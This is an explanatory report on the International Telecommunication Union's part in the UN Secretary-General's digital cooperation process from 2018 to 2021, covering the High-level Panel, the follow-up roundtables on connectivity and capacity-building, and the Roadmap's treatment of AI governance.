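# The ITU and the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, 2018 to 2021

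## How did the UN's digital cooperation process begin, and what part did the ITU have in the Panel?

Between 2018 and 2021 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, tried to work out how governments, companies and others should cooperate on digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He convened an expert panel, had groups of governments and organizations work through its recommendations, published his own plan (the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation) and created a new post, the Envoy on Technology. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Geneva, the UN's existing agency for information and communication technologies, took part at each stage. It had a leading role in getting people connected and training officials, and a smaller one on AI.

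### The ITU

Governments founded the ITU in 1865 so that telegrams could cross borders. It became a UN specialized agency in 1949, according to ITU's *Partnering for an inclusive, intelligent, and sustainable digital future*. It has three sectors. In the radio sector, governments decide how radio frequencies are used and coordinate satellites so that their signals do not interfere. The agenda of a 2019 conference in Egypt, for example, included frequencies for 5G mobile networks. The standardization sector brings together engineers from governments and companies to write technical standards, so that equipment from different makers works together. The development sector helps poorer countries build and regulate networks, and collects statistics on who is online.

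The ITU's members are 193 governments and some 900 companies, universities and other organizations, but only the governments vote. Every four years the members meet in a Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets policy, elects the ITU's own Secretary-General (in these years Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer) and chooses the 48 states that sit on its Council. The Council meets once a year and leaves much of the preparatory debate to working groups.

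As a specialized agency, the ITU has its own founding treaty, budget and elected head, so Guterres did not appoint Zhao and could not give him orders. Both sat on the Chief Executives Board (CEB), which the Secretary-General chairs, but the heads of UN organizations only coordinate their work there. Guterres could therefore set up a panel on his own authority and ask the ITU to help, but only the ITU's member states could give it a new mandate or take one away.

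Those states had discussed some of these issues before, at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the ITU organized in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The summit led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN discussion meeting with no power to make decisions, and a list of "action lines" that UN agencies divide among themselves, with the ITU leading on infrastructure, security and the regulatory environment. Agencies and governments review that work at a yearly WSIS Forum in Geneva, which the ITU runs with three other UN bodies.

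### The Panel

Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the Panel) on 12 July 2018. He argued that diplomacy was not keeping pace with digital change. In a statement quoted in FAO's *High Level Panel on Digital Cooperation launched by the UN Secretary General* (2018), he called the "current means and levels of international cooperation" unequal to the challenge. Jovan Kurbalija, co-director of the Panel's secretariat, later told a European conference that Guterres had responded to frequent calls for a space to discuss digital developments, according to Digital Watch's *Digital cooperation* (2019).

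The world already seemed to have enough places to discuss digital cooperation. In its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation cited a UN count of 680 separate mechanisms for digital cooperation in 2015 and put the later figure at over a thousand. The Panel complained that these mechanisms overlapped and had no simple entry point, so a small country or company with little money could hardly make itself heard.

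The terms of reference gave the Panel nine months to recommend how governments, companies, civil society and technical bodies could cooperate, taking into account the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The Panel also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and "fully respect current UN structures", which formally left the agencies' mandates unchanged.

Melinda Gates, co-chair of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, executive chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, led the Panel. The other 18 members included Vinton Cerf of Google, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, the economist Jean Tirole, and ministers from Botswana, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The United Nations announced that all 20 served in a personal capacity. Kurbalija and Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, ran a secretariat of thirteen people, three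 of them interns. Eight governments, several foundations and the IGF's secretariat funded it.

The consultations were large for such a small staff. The Panel collected concerns and ideas in autumn 2018, then tested draft recommendations in spring 2019 on the people it had consulted. It counted 125 events and meetings, 167 written submissions and contact with more than 4,000 individuals from 104 states and some 80 international organizations. Of the roughly 1,200 core participants, 40 percent were women and 3 percent were under 30, and the members conceded that they had not fully avoided a skew towards men and the West. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's development, backed the effort but complained that Guterres had not been transparent enough in choosing the Panel's members, and it wanted a clearer mandate.

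The main events up to the end of 2021 ran as follows.

- **12 July 2018:** Guterres convenes the Panel.
- **September 2018:** The Panel holds its first meeting in person. Guterres issues a strategy on new technologies that already floats the idea of a "Tech Envoy".
- **22–23 January 2019:** The Panel meets in Geneva.
- **10 June 2019:** The Panel delivers its report.
- **Late 2019:** Governments and organizations form follow-up roundtables, expert groups that work out how to carry out the recommendations.
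- **11 June 2020:** Guterres launches the Roadmap, his response to the Panel, in a report dated 29 May.
- **3 September 2020:** Guterres receives a paper of options for the future of global digital cooperation, after consultations that EuroDIG's *NEWS on the Follow up Process on Digital Cooperation* lists.
- **January 2021:** Guterres appoints his first Envoy on Technology.
- **September 2021:** Guterres publishes *Our Common Agenda*, in which he proposes a Global Digital Compact for governments to agree.

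### What the ITU put in

There is very little evidence of what the ITU contributed to the Panel. The firmest is an annex in which the Panel thanked about seventy partners, in alphabetical order, for their help with its consultations. The ITU is among them, with its name slightly wrong ("Telecommunications"). The Panel did not describe what any partner had done, and the list also includes Verizon, Hangzhou Normal University and the Web Summit, so being listed does not show how much the ITU contributed.

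The annexes are more specific about staff and money. Neither the secretariat list nor the donor list, which covers contributions in kind as well as cash, includes the ITU. The secretariat list does include one person on loan from the much smaller IGF secretariat, Chengetai Masango, who was there for the first four months.

The record shows no written submission from the ITU, but the Panel's report identifies who sent only a few of the 167 submissions, including Microsoft and the Latin American rights group Derechos Digitales, so the ITU may have sent one of the others. The record also doesn't show whether the ITU hosted any of the Panel's ten thematic workshops and ten town halls, because the report doesn't name the hosts. The Panel met in Geneva, where the ITU is based, in January 2019, but this doesn't show that the ITU was involved, since many UN bodies meet there.

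The WSIS Forum of April 2019 would have been a good place for the Panel to try out its drafts, given its timing and the more than 3,000 people from over 150 countries who were due to attend. Zhao's opening speech, in the transcript of ITU's *WSIS Forum 2019 Opening Ceremony* (2019), covered the Forum's history, 5G and the sponsors but did not mention the Panel. The Panel may have done so in a session later in the week. It reported taking part in 44 digital policy events but did not name them.

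In one endnote, the Panel wrote that it "has been informed" of a joint effort on connectivity that the ITU was preparing with the World Bank and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency. The Panel did not say who had told it, but this is the only passage in the report suggesting that somebody had briefed the Panel on ITU work in progress.

Guterres wanted an independent contribution from people outside the UN system, and no Panel member held a post at any UN agency, so the absence of ITU officials was not necessarily a snub. The record is too thin to credit the ITU with any particular idea in the report.

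### The report and the ITU's place in it

The recommendations come in five groups. The members endorsed the report as a whole, though not all of them supported every item.

1. **An inclusive digital economy and society.** Every adult should have affordable access to digital networks by 2030. The Panel also asked for a platform for sharing "digital public goods" (software, data and content that anyone may use), policies to include women and marginalized groups, and agreed measures of inclusion.
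2. **Human and institutional capacity.** Regional and global "help desks" would advise governments and others on digital policy.
3. **Human rights and human agency.** The UN should review how human rights law applies to new technologies, and social media companies should respond to concerns about abuses. Recommendation 3C deals with AI.
4. **Trust, security and stability.** States and others should develop a global commitment on digital trust and security.
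5. **Global digital cooperation.** Guterres should consult on new governance arrangements, for which the Panel sketched three models, and might appoint a technology envoy.

The chapter that sets these out never names the ITU. This is odd in at least two places. The help desks resemble work that the ITU's development sector already does, but the Panel suggested that bodies such as the African Union should lead them, together with the UN's regional commissions. The Panel also called for measures of digital inclusion, to be published by bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and "the UN", without naming the ITU, which already published an index of digital development.

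The ITU does better in the body of the report. The Panel drew up an inventory of ways in which the UN adds value, under seven headings, and ITU activities appear under four:

| What the UN does | ITU activities the Panel cited |
|---|---|
| Convening | The AI for Good summit, the WSIS Forum, the Global Symposium for Regulators, and the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) set up in 2010 |
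| Setting standards | The standardization sector |
| Partnerships on specific issues | EQUALS, a 2016 partnership on the digital gender gap |
| Ranking and measuring | The *Measuring the Information Society* report and the Global Cybersecurity Index |

The Panel also cited a cybersecurity centre that the ITU runs with Oman for 22 Arab countries, guidelines on protecting children online, and ITU figures on how many more men than women use the internet.

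Under "providing a space for debating values and norms", the Panel's inventory listed the IGF and an AI initiative at UNESCO, but nothing from the ITU. On AI, then, the Panel saw the ITU as a host and a writer of technical standards, and that role stayed roughly the same. The inventory also listed nothing from the ITU under developing the capacity of member states, although capacity-building soon became one of the ITU's main roles in the follow-up.

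The Panel also criticized some agencies for trying to expand their mandates to cover digital issues, which often fit no agency's traditional mandate, "causing overlaps and friction". It did not name those agencies, but cited the Broadband Commission and EQUALS as examples of agencies handling the problem by working together. Some participants in the Panel's discussions would have preferred to strengthen existing agencies rather than design anything new. The members could not agree on a single vision, so they published three models and left the choice to a later consultation.

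### Zhao's welcome

The timing suited the ITU because its Council's session, from 10 to 20 June 2019, opened on the day the Panel's report was published. Fabrizio Hochschild, the UN official whom Guterres had picked to take the recommendations forward, briefed the delegates on a Monday, either the 10th or the 17th. In ITU's *How we can foster digital cooperation in the 'age of interdependence'*, Zhao writes that Hochschild told them the ITU was and would remain a key partner in refining the recommendations. Hochschild also stressed that companies, civil society and others besides governments had to be involved. His message was friendly but did not commit Guterres to anything specific.

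In a warm statement, Zhao thanked the Panel for recognizing the ITU's value and went through its citations of ITU work almost item by item. He tied the target of affordable access for every adult by 2030 to the ITU's own mandate, saying that closing the digital divide was a core task and that all three sectors worked on it. He cited ITU statistics showing that just over half the world's population was online at the end of 2018. He did not mention human rights, the three governance models, the possible envoy or the remark about stretched mandates, and he referred to AI only in the name of a summit. Zhao ended by looking forward to further cooperation with the Panel, although it had finished its work with the report, as Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* notes.

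### The member states

Zhao could welcome the report by himself, but the ITU could not act on it without its member governments, and they disagreed about whether to discuss it at all. The Council's working group on internet policy met in Geneva on 19 and 20 September 2019 under a Saudi chairman, Majed Al-Mazyed. Saudi Arabia submitted a paper arguing that most of the Panel's five sets of recommendations fell within the group's mandate. According to ITU's *Report of the thirteenth meeting of the Council Working Group* (2019), members appreciated the Panel's work but disagreed about what to do next. Some thought that other forums were already discussing the report and that this group might be the wrong place for it. Others replied that the group should take up the recommendations because many of them directly concerned the ITU and international internet policy. The minutes do not name the countries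 on either side. The group "noted" the Saudi paper, which in such meetings means that it took no further action.

Saudi Arabia also sent a paper with the same title, *Contribution by the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2019), to the Council's working group on WSIS and the Sustainable Development Goals, which met on 25 September and had received the Panel's report as an information document in August. Whatever that group said about the report, it had not become a regular topic by the following February. In ITU's *Summary of the 35th Meeting* (2020), digital cooperation comes up in Zhao's welcome and in a briefing on the latest IGF, while the group spent its time on the WSIS Forum, its prizes and the ITU's action lines.

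The September meeting on internet policy had a similar argument about AI. Russia proposed in a paper that the group discuss the role of states in regulating AI internationally, and consider a system for monitoring AI safety across borders. Some members replied that the ITU's standardization sector was already doing related work, or that the paper could go to experts preparing a policy forum for 2021. Others wanted to discuss it at the meeting. The group noted this paper too. Saudi Arabia had separately suggested AI policy as a subject for the group's next public consultations, while Britain, Brazil and the United States had suggested various questions about internet access. The members settled on "new and emerging" technologies for sustainable development, in a text that does not mention AI, and a second topic, expanding internet connectivity.

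## Which follow-up roundtables did the ITU lead, and what came of them?

While the ITU's member states argued about where to discuss the Panel's report, Hochschild's team was recruiting organizations to carry out its recommendations. By autumn 2019 the team had emailed more than 400 organizations and briefed groups of states such as the G77, a bloc of developing countries. It had received more than 80 written replies when it summarized them in a paper headed "High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation", and the total later passed 100.

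In the replies, connectivity and help desks met little opposition, but some larger countries resisted political commitments on security and on new governance arrangements. The ITU ended up leading on connectivity and help desks.

### How the roundtables worked

Hochschild's team sorted the recommendations into eight follow-up roundtables. It planned three champions for each, including a UN body, and chose them from the organizations that had volunteered. According to the UN web page *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, the team looked for experience, earlier involvement with the Panel, and a spread of regions and types of organization. Each roundtable would also have 10 to 20 key constituents, who would contribute expertise without leading.

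The groups met online, starting in December 2019. At the first meetings they were supposed to agree on a realistic result for the September 2020 General Assembly session, set milestones for the year and identify who else should take part. They had until spring to send Guterres their advice. The UN's descriptions of the process don't say how often the groups met after the first meetings, so it is hard to judge how much work went into the advice.

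It is also hard to trace how Guterres used the groups' contributions. In the Roadmap, published as the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), he called them "invaluable" but credited only one idea, a fundraising strategy for the IGF, to a particular roundtable. From September 2020 the groups worked on putting the Roadmap into practice, with plans that ran to the end of 2021.

Zhao reported the ITU's roles to its Council in March 2020, in ITU's *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2020). He listed the ITU as both champion and key constituent for connectivity, apparently by mistake. The 2021 edition adds digital public goods.

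| Roundtable | ITU's role |
|---|---|
| 1A Global connectivity | Champion, with Uganda and UNICEF |
| 1B Digital public goods | None listed in 2020; participant by March 2021 |
| 1C/D Digital inclusion and data | Key constituent |
| 2 Digital help desks | Champion, with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) |
| 3A/B Digital human rights | None listed |
| 3C Artificial intelligence | Key constituent |
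| 4 Digital trust and security | Key constituent |
| 5A/B Digital cooperation architecture | Key constituent |

### Connectivity

The Panel wanted affordable access for every adult, but some organizations that had written to Hochschild's team warned that a connection alone would achieve little. They wanted local people to own and help design the networks, and programmes to pay for training, local content and the upkeep of devices.

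According to the Roadmap, about 93 percent of the world's population lived within reach of mobile broadband or other internet services, but only 53.6 percent used the internet, which left 3.6 billion people offline. By those figures, roughly 85 percent of the people offline lived within range of a service. Guterres blamed high prices, a lack of digital skills and markets too poor to attract companies. In 19 of the least developed countries, five gigabytes of fixed broadband cost more than a fifth of average monthly income. In Myanmar, however, the price of a SIM card fell from $150 in 2013 to $1.50 two years later, after the country opened its market to competition.

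Guterres saw a central problem in the lack of agreement on how much connectivity a person needs and what counts as affordable. Without such baselines, he argued, it would be difficult to set targets, estimate costs and build a fund to cover them. For affordability, he pointed to two existing targets of the ITU-UNESCO Broadband Commission: a gigabyte of mobile data for at most 2 percent of average monthly income, or basic broadband in developing countries for less than 2 percent of monthly national income per person.

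This part of the Roadmap draws heavily on the ITU. Four of the six footnotes that source its figures cite the ITU or the Broadband Commission, and Guterres described Giga, an ITU project, as an inspiration. But the ITU collects statistics on internet use for the whole UN, so he would probably have cited it no matter who led the roundtable.

Guterres committed the UN to five actions on connectivity: supporting work on a baseline, convening investors, promoting new models such as Giga, encouraging rules that help small internet providers, and speeding up discussions on connectivity in emergencies. The roundtable's workplan of 29 March 2021 divides these among the members.

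The ITU chaired the work on the baseline, with the mobile operators' association GSMA as its partner and Microsoft, Vodafone and the Internet Society among the members. It planned to have initial data for an ITU statistics meeting in December 2020 and to finish the framework by the end of March 2021. It missed the March date. According to the United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021), a progress report from late April, the group was still developing the framework, with preliminary results due by the end of June.

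The group now planned more than a single threshold. It would list the things that make connectivity possible, define what each should achieve at a "basic" and at a "meaningful" stage, and choose indicators to measure the results. "Meaningful" means that people can afford the connection, use it safely and benefit from it. The ITU and the Envoy's Office announced the finished targets in April 2022, about a year after the workplan's deadline. Guterres had promised only to "support efforts" towards a baseline, so he technically kept his promise, but the world still had no agreed baseline at the end of 2021.

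The ITU, UNICEF and Hochschild's office were to bring investors together, with the same March deadline for a concept. The workplan defined success as meeting an "initial target amount" in pledges, but nobody had filled in the amount. The April progress report describes no meeting of investors, only Giga's plans for its own financing instrument.

In September 2020 the ITU estimated that it would cost $428 billion by 2030 to connect 90 percent of the three billion people aged ten and over who were still offline, according to the United Nations' *High-level Thematic Debate on Digital Cooperation and Connectivity* (2021). The progress report gives the same sum for connecting all of them. Guterres had suggested basing such estimates on the baseline, but the ITU published its estimate before the baseline came out.

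**Giga** produced more results than any other part of the connectivity work. The ITU and UNICEF were already running the project when Guterres wrote the Roadmap. It maps schools, helps governments find funding and connects schools to the internet, with the aim of reaching every school in the world by 2030. By March 2021, 19 countries had joined and Giga had mapped more than 800,000 schools, but it had connected only about 3,000, in pilot projects in Kenya, Sierra Leone, Kazakhstan, Brazil and the eastern Caribbean. Many of the mapped schools presumably had a connection already, but the number still to be connected was very large. The workplan proposed counting the schools and countries but set no target for either.

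The UN had promised only to promote Giga, so those 3,000 schools are better evidence of what the ITU and UNICEF could do together than of what the roundtable added.

Microsoft and the World Bank led on rules for small internet providers, but the April progress report does not mention the subject. The workplan did not yet have a confirmed chair for emergencies. By April, the World Food Programme, the ITU, the UN refugee agency and the GSMA were setting up a working group on emergencies. The group would begin by mapping existing initiatives and writing its terms of reference.

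According to the ITU, the number of people who had never used the internet had fallen to 2.9 billion by December 2021. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who ran the ITU's development bureau, attributed the rise in use to the pandemic (Internet Governance Forum, transcript of *OF #65 Strengthening Global Digital Capacity Development*, 2021).

### From help desks to a joint facility

The second recommendation, for help desks led by regional bodies, changed more before it reached the Roadmap. Some respondents to Hochschild's team thought help desks could show funders where demand was greatest. Others asked how inclusive a help desk would be if the regional organization behind it had a poor record on human rights or on working with non-governmental groups. Another suggestion was to build on the material the IGF had gathered over the years, which its underfunded secretariat had never managed to organize consistently.

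The ITU and UNDP began by mapping existing training programmes and looking for gaps. By the time Guterres wrote the Roadmap, he described help desks as only "one potential solution". He argued that much digital training followed what providers offered instead of what countries needed, and called for better evidence on which approaches work.

So Guterres instead promised that the ITU and UNDP would expand their mapping and add a detailed assessment of needs. The UN would launch a broad network of organizations that provide or support training, which could also pass governments' requests for help to suitable providers. The ITU and UNDP would lead a new joint facility for digital capacity development. He also promised more support inside countries.

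Regional bodies thus lost the leading role the Panel had intended for them. The capacity-building workplan of March 2021 names seven potential members of the network, of which five are UN bodies and none is a regional organization. Guterres did not explain the change. The doubts about regional organizations may have been one reason, and another may have been that the two agencies asked to lead the roundtable already ran their own training.

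The mapping came late and seems to have dropped the needs assessment, which was half its purpose. The ITU and UNDP used an online survey and their existing budgets, and they planned to finish in April 2021. That month the UN promised the result for early summer and described it as a "snapshot" of suppliers inside and outside the UN system, without mentioning the needs assessment. By December there was an online database of more than 100 providers, with hundreds of training resources under nine headings. The database helps an official find a course, but it does little about Guterres's complaint that training was driven by supply.

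UNDP (2021) announced the launch of the joint facility on 19 May 2021, slightly later than the workplan's target of April. The facility was meant mainly for governments. It would direct them to existing ITU and UNDP training, look for unmet needs, develop new programmes where necessary and help carry out digital strategies.

The UN launched the network on schedule in December 2021, at the IGF's annual meeting in Katowice, Poland, after about 18 months of work involving more than 30 organizations. The clearing house was less far along. Maria Francesca Spatolisano, then in charge of the Envoy's Office, said at the launch that the network "will provide" one and that the joint facility would run it.

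Support inside countries is harder to assess. In October 2020 the UN set up a team to help its country offices carry out the Roadmap, with the ITU as a standing member. The workplan also proposed a "Digital Service Corps" of local young professionals, to be tested in Giga and launched by the end of 2021. Guterres had promised only to explore building on the UN's volunteer programme, and the April progress report doesn't mention the corps.

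At the launch in Katowice, Tereza Horejsova of Diplo, an organization that trains officials from developing countries, congratulated the ITU and UNDP on drawing political attention to the subject but said that matching supply with demand was "simply not enough". In her experience, many developing countries lacked the capacity to take a meaningful part in global policy discussions and needed individual guidance that they would not get from a database. She also wanted the network to learn from others who had tried this kind of mapping before. Diplo sells training, so it has an interest in the matter, but her objection is close to what Guterres had written in the Roadmap.

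The joint facility came closer to what she was asking for, on a small scale. In February 2022 UNDP (2022) described its first two results. In Moldova, the two agencies combined UNDP's assessment of the country's digital readiness with the ITU's country profile and wrote the government a "compact" that set out gaps and opportunities for its next digital strategy. Moldova had good internet infrastructure, but more than 20,000 pupils had gone without schooling during the pandemic in the spring of 2020 because they lacked computers or teaching platforms. The other result was an online course for civil servants in small island states, which opened on 31 January 2022 and was made with the UN Capital Development Fund.

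## What did the Panel and the Roadmap propose on AI, and where did that leave the ITU?

The ITU had much less say on AI than on connectivity or training. The Panel put its AI proposals into one paragraph, Recommendation 3C, and Hochschild's team assigned the follow-up to others. But the ITU was already coordinating AI work among UN agencies under a separate plan from 2019, which gave it more to do on AI than the Roadmap did.

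### What Recommendation 3C asked for

Recommendation 3C, as the United Nations reprinted it in a footnote to the Roadmap, is four sentences long. The first says that developers should design "autonomous intelligent systems" so that people can explain the systems' decisions and humans are accountable for their use. These are separate requirements, since a bank might know exactly why its software refused a loan without anyone there taking responsibility for the refusal, or it might take responsibility for software that nobody there understands. The Panel did not specify who should get the explanation (the customer, a regulator, a court) or how detailed it should be.

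The Panel also proposed audits and certification schemes to monitor whether AI systems comply with "engineering and ethical standards". An engineering standard might specify how to test a system's accuracy, and an ethical one might prohibit certain kinds of discrimination. Auditors need precise standards to check against, and in 2019 there were few. Guterres later counted over 160 sets of AI principles worldwide, but auditors can't check a principle as general as fairness until someone turns it into a test.

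The Panel wanted "multi-stakeholder and multilateral approaches" to writing these standards, meaning that companies, researchers and civil society should take part and governments should work together. The ITU's standardization sector already comes fairly close to this mix, but the Panel did not give the job to the ITU or anyone else.

In the third sentence, the Panel wrote that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines". The obvious case is a weapon that picks and attacks its own targets, but the wording would also cover a hospital system that decides which patients get a ventilator. Finally, the Panel called for more cooperation to "think through" how standards and principles such as transparency and non-bias should work in different social settings.

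The Panel addressed its two other recommendations on human rights to Guterres and to social media companies. Recommendation 3C was easy to agree with but hard to carry out because it has no addressee or deadline.

### Who led the AI roundtable

The follow-up roundtable on AI met on 16 December 2019. The UN's note of the meeting lists five champions instead of the planned three: Finland, France, the Future of Life Institute, UN Global Pulse and the office of Special Adviser Hochschild. The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies and had campaigned against autonomous weapons. Global Pulse is the Secretary-General's initiative on using data and AI for development.

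Both UN champions therefore worked for Guterres. The UN's places on connectivity and capacity-building had gone to agencies with programmes of their own, but the Secretary-General's staff kept the lead on AI. The ITU was a key constituent, and in March 2021 it still described itself as only a participant in the AI group. It may not have wanted a larger role, because its member states had argued that September over whether to discuss the international regulation of AI at all, and some of them would almost certainly have objected if Zhao had led a group on the subject.

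UNESCO's position is less clear. The note does not list it as a champion, but the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's (CEB) *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020) records that Guy Ryder called it a "Co-Champion" of 3C in July 2020. Ryder chaired the High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP), the CEB committee in which senior officials from UN organizations coordinate policy and programmes. UNESCO could have joined the champions after December, or Ryder could have used the term loosely. Either way, he described UNESCO as more closely involved in the AI follow-up than the ITU ever claimed to be.

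### The three gaps

The Roadmap contains five paragraphs of analysis on AI and two of proposals. In it, Guterres cited a forecast that AI would add nearly $4 trillion in value to global markets by 2022. He named two dangers, weapons that can kill without human intervention and deepfakes, which people had already used to sway public opinion. He also wrote that the Panel's AI recommendation had drawn "hundreds of responses", but that just over 100 organizations had sent feedback on the whole report. These figures seem inconsistent unless he was counting comments or including responses from other channels.

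He then set out three gaps that the existing AI initiatives had left.

The first is representation: developing countries had a lot to gain from AI but were largely absent from the most prominent forums on it. In a footnote, Guterres described the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as a coalition of "mainly like-minded" states. France, one of the roundtable's champions, was a founder of that partnership. The footnote also covers the OECD's AI observatory, the ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE, and the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society. It does not mention the ITU, even where it deals with technical standards.

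The second gap is in coordination. No common platform connected the 160-odd sets of principles, and countries outside the existing groupings had no easy way to take part. The Panel had made the same complaint about digital cooperation in general.

The third is capacity. Governments needed more expertise to oversee AI and a better understanding of how it could help with the Sustainable Development Goals. The ITU established AI for Good in 2017 to find practical uses of AI for the goals and connect their developers with officials and companies that could spread them, according to Electronic Specifier's *United Nations AI meet gives everyone a voice*. Guterres wrote that the AI for Good summit "is aimed at filling this gap", but that without a "broader, more systematic attempt" to use AI's potential and limit its risks, the world was missing opportunities to use it for the public good.

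Guterres was politely calling the AI for Good summit insufficient. By contrast, he cited UNESCO's work on the ethics of AI, without qualification, as an example of how the UN can ensure inclusiveness. He offered no evidence of what AI for Good had or had not achieved, so it is difficult to judge whether his criticism was fair, but it is plausible. A summit can introduce a health ministry to a company with a diagnostic tool, but the ministry will still need people who can tell whether the tool works.

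### From 3C to an advisory body

To address all three gaps, Guterres announced that he intended to establish a "multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation", made up of member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. It would advise him and the international community on AI that is "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable and promotes peace". It could also share good practice, provide a place to exchange views on standards and compliance, and spread the work of other UN entities.

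Very little of 3C's content survived in the Roadmap's paragraphs on AI.

| Recommendation 3C | The Roadmap on AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People can explain a system's decisions | Nothing specific; AI should be "trustworthy" | Dropped |
| Humans are accountable for its use | Nothing specific; governments need expertise for oversight | Dropped |
| Audits and certification monitor compliance | The advisory body could host an exchange of views on compliance | Softened |
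| Stakeholders and governments develop standards | The body could host an exchange of views on standardization | Softened |
| Machines make no life-and-death decisions | Guterres agrees and repeats his call to ban lethal autonomous weapons | Kept, but only for weapons |
| Stakeholders work out principles such as transparency and non-bias | AI must not deepen inequality or discrimination; no mention of transparency | Partly kept |
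| Stakeholders cooperate more closely | An advisory body | Made more concrete |

The Roadmap weakened the Panel's proposal for audits more than its other proposals on AI. The Panel wanted somebody to check AI systems against standards, but Guterres instead offered a forum where people could discuss how others were doing this. The Roadmap's closest equivalent to an audit is in its human rights section, where he assigned the UN's human rights office to write guidance for the UN system on due diligence and impact assessments for new technologies. The office was still coordinating that work in July 2022.

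On weapons, the Panel had only stated a principle, while Guterres wanted a global ban. But he proposed no new UN action, and only pointed out that governments were already discussing the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms.

The Secretary-General did not explain these changes. The most likely reason is that he had no power to make anyone audit an AI system or adopt a standard, but could set up an advisory body on his own authority, as he had done with the Panel. The UN was also better suited to addressing the three gaps than to carrying out 3C. Almost every country is a member, so it has a good claim to speak up for countries that other forums leave out, but a weaker claim to technical expertise in making software explainable.

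The body's possible functions closely resembled work the ITU already did, which was awkward for the ITU. AI for Good shared good practice, the standardization sector discussed AI standards, and a yearly ITU compendium publicized the AI projects of other UN agencies. Guterres did include a safeguard, saying that the exchange of views on standards and compliance should happen "while taking into account existing mandates and institutions". This wording did not rule out duplication, and it was weaker than the Panel's terms of reference, which had required the Panel to "fully respect" the UN's structures.

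The overlap looks even larger in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of the plan. It gives the body three tasks: to build global capacity for developing and using AI, to address the lack of representation in global discussions, and to harness AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. The first task replaces advice with capacity-building, which the ITU was coordinating across the UN, and the third is more or less the purpose of AI for Good. The summary was publicity, and the Roadmap's more careful wording is a better guide to what Guterres meant, but anyone who read only the summary could reasonably have wondered what would be left for the ITU to do.

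### The ITU's other route

The ITU's strongest position on AI came from the CEB. In 2019 the CEB endorsed a "system-wide strategic approach and road map for supporting capacity development on artificial intelligence", which the ITU had coordinated and the HLCP had approved. (This is a different document from Guterres's Roadmap of 2020.) The ITU became the lead agency for carrying out the 2019 plan, but only "in a collaborative manner within existing mechanisms", which in practice meant working through the UN agencies that already supported AI for Good.

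In July 2020, about a year after the CEB endorsed the strategy, Preetam Maloor, who ran the ITU's emerging technologies division, updated the HLCP on its progress. The work he described was mostly taking stock of what was already being done. The ITU was comparing existing UN projects with the strategy's plan of action to find gaps. With the UN Environment Programme and others, it was also listing AI resources inside and outside the UN that agencies could use. It was preparing a third edition of its compendium, which it hoped to develop into a catalogue of AI tools and data sets.

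The compendium appeared that September. It covered around 260 projects by 36 UN bodies, almost 75 percent more than the year before. Some of that growth must reflect new projects, but some may only show that agencies had become better at reporting them, and a count of projects doesn't reveal whether any of them helped a government to use or oversee AI. (A later edition, which the ITU and UNESCO launched together, lists more than 400 projects by 47 agencies.)

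The pandemic also led the ITU to turn its yearly AI for Good summit into a year-round online programme in 2020, with close to 40 UN partners and Switzerland as co-convener. This made it easier to attend from countries that could not afford to send a delegation to Geneva, so it may have helped to narrow the first of Guterres's gaps as well as the third.

The ITU's work on AI in health care came closer to 3C than anything in the Roadmap did. With the World Health Organization, the ITU ran a group that was developing a way to benchmark the performance of medical AI on 20 kinds of problem, including breast cancer, skin lesions and loss of vision. An auditor of medical AI would need such benchmarks. The group was still working towards them in 2021, and they would cover only performance, such as how often a system misses a tumour, and not who is accountable for its mistakes.

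### UNESCO takes ethics

UNESCO was meanwhile writing the ethical half of the standards that 3C had called for. In November 2019 its member states instructed it to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI. States adopt such a recommendation together, but it does not bind them as a treaty would. An expert group published a first draft in May 2020, the same month that Guterres dated the Roadmap. The ITU had no such instruction from its member states to set norms for AI, and its lead on capacity came from the heads of other UN organizations.

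The ITU did contribute to the ethics text, as one of twelve UN bodies, along with Global Pulse and Hochschild's office, that drafted joint comments on UNESCO's first version. When the HLCP discussed these comments on 29 July 2020, several members wanted bolder language, including a call for a stronger international legal framework to protect human rights. Others asked for definitions of "ethics" and "artificial intelligence". Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, who was moderating, replied that the UN system might not be able to agree on any. The members also wanted the text to cover impact assessments, companies' duty of due diligence, and accountability. These additions would bring the text closer to 3C than the Roadmap's own AI paragraphs are.

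UNESCO's 193 member states unanimously adopted the recommendation in November 2021, according to a speaker in the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Innovation Responsible Development and Ethical Imperatives* (2025).

### The working group

At the same meeting in July 2020, the HLCP considered setting up a permanent group of agencies on AI. The paper under discussion proposed a group on the ethics of AI, which UNESCO could lead. Members liked the idea but disagreed about the group's scope. Some wanted it to cover only ethics, while others wanted it to cover all AI issues, the ethics of other new technologies such as biotechnology and neurotechnology, or even connectivity and the rest of the Roadmap's agenda. Members proposed several organizations to lead the group alongside UNESCO, but the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination does not name them.

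The group's scope affected how large a role the ITU could expect. In a group on AI in general, it could point to the 2019 strategy and expect to share the lead, whereas in a group on ethics it would have been one contributor among many, as it was in drafting the comments.

The HLCP took the broader option and decided at its October 2020 session to establish an inter-agency working group on AI, led jointly by UNESCO and the ITU, to make the UN's AI policies and programmes more coherent. The group would draw on the ITU's stocktaking. In March 2021 it was still working on its terms of reference.

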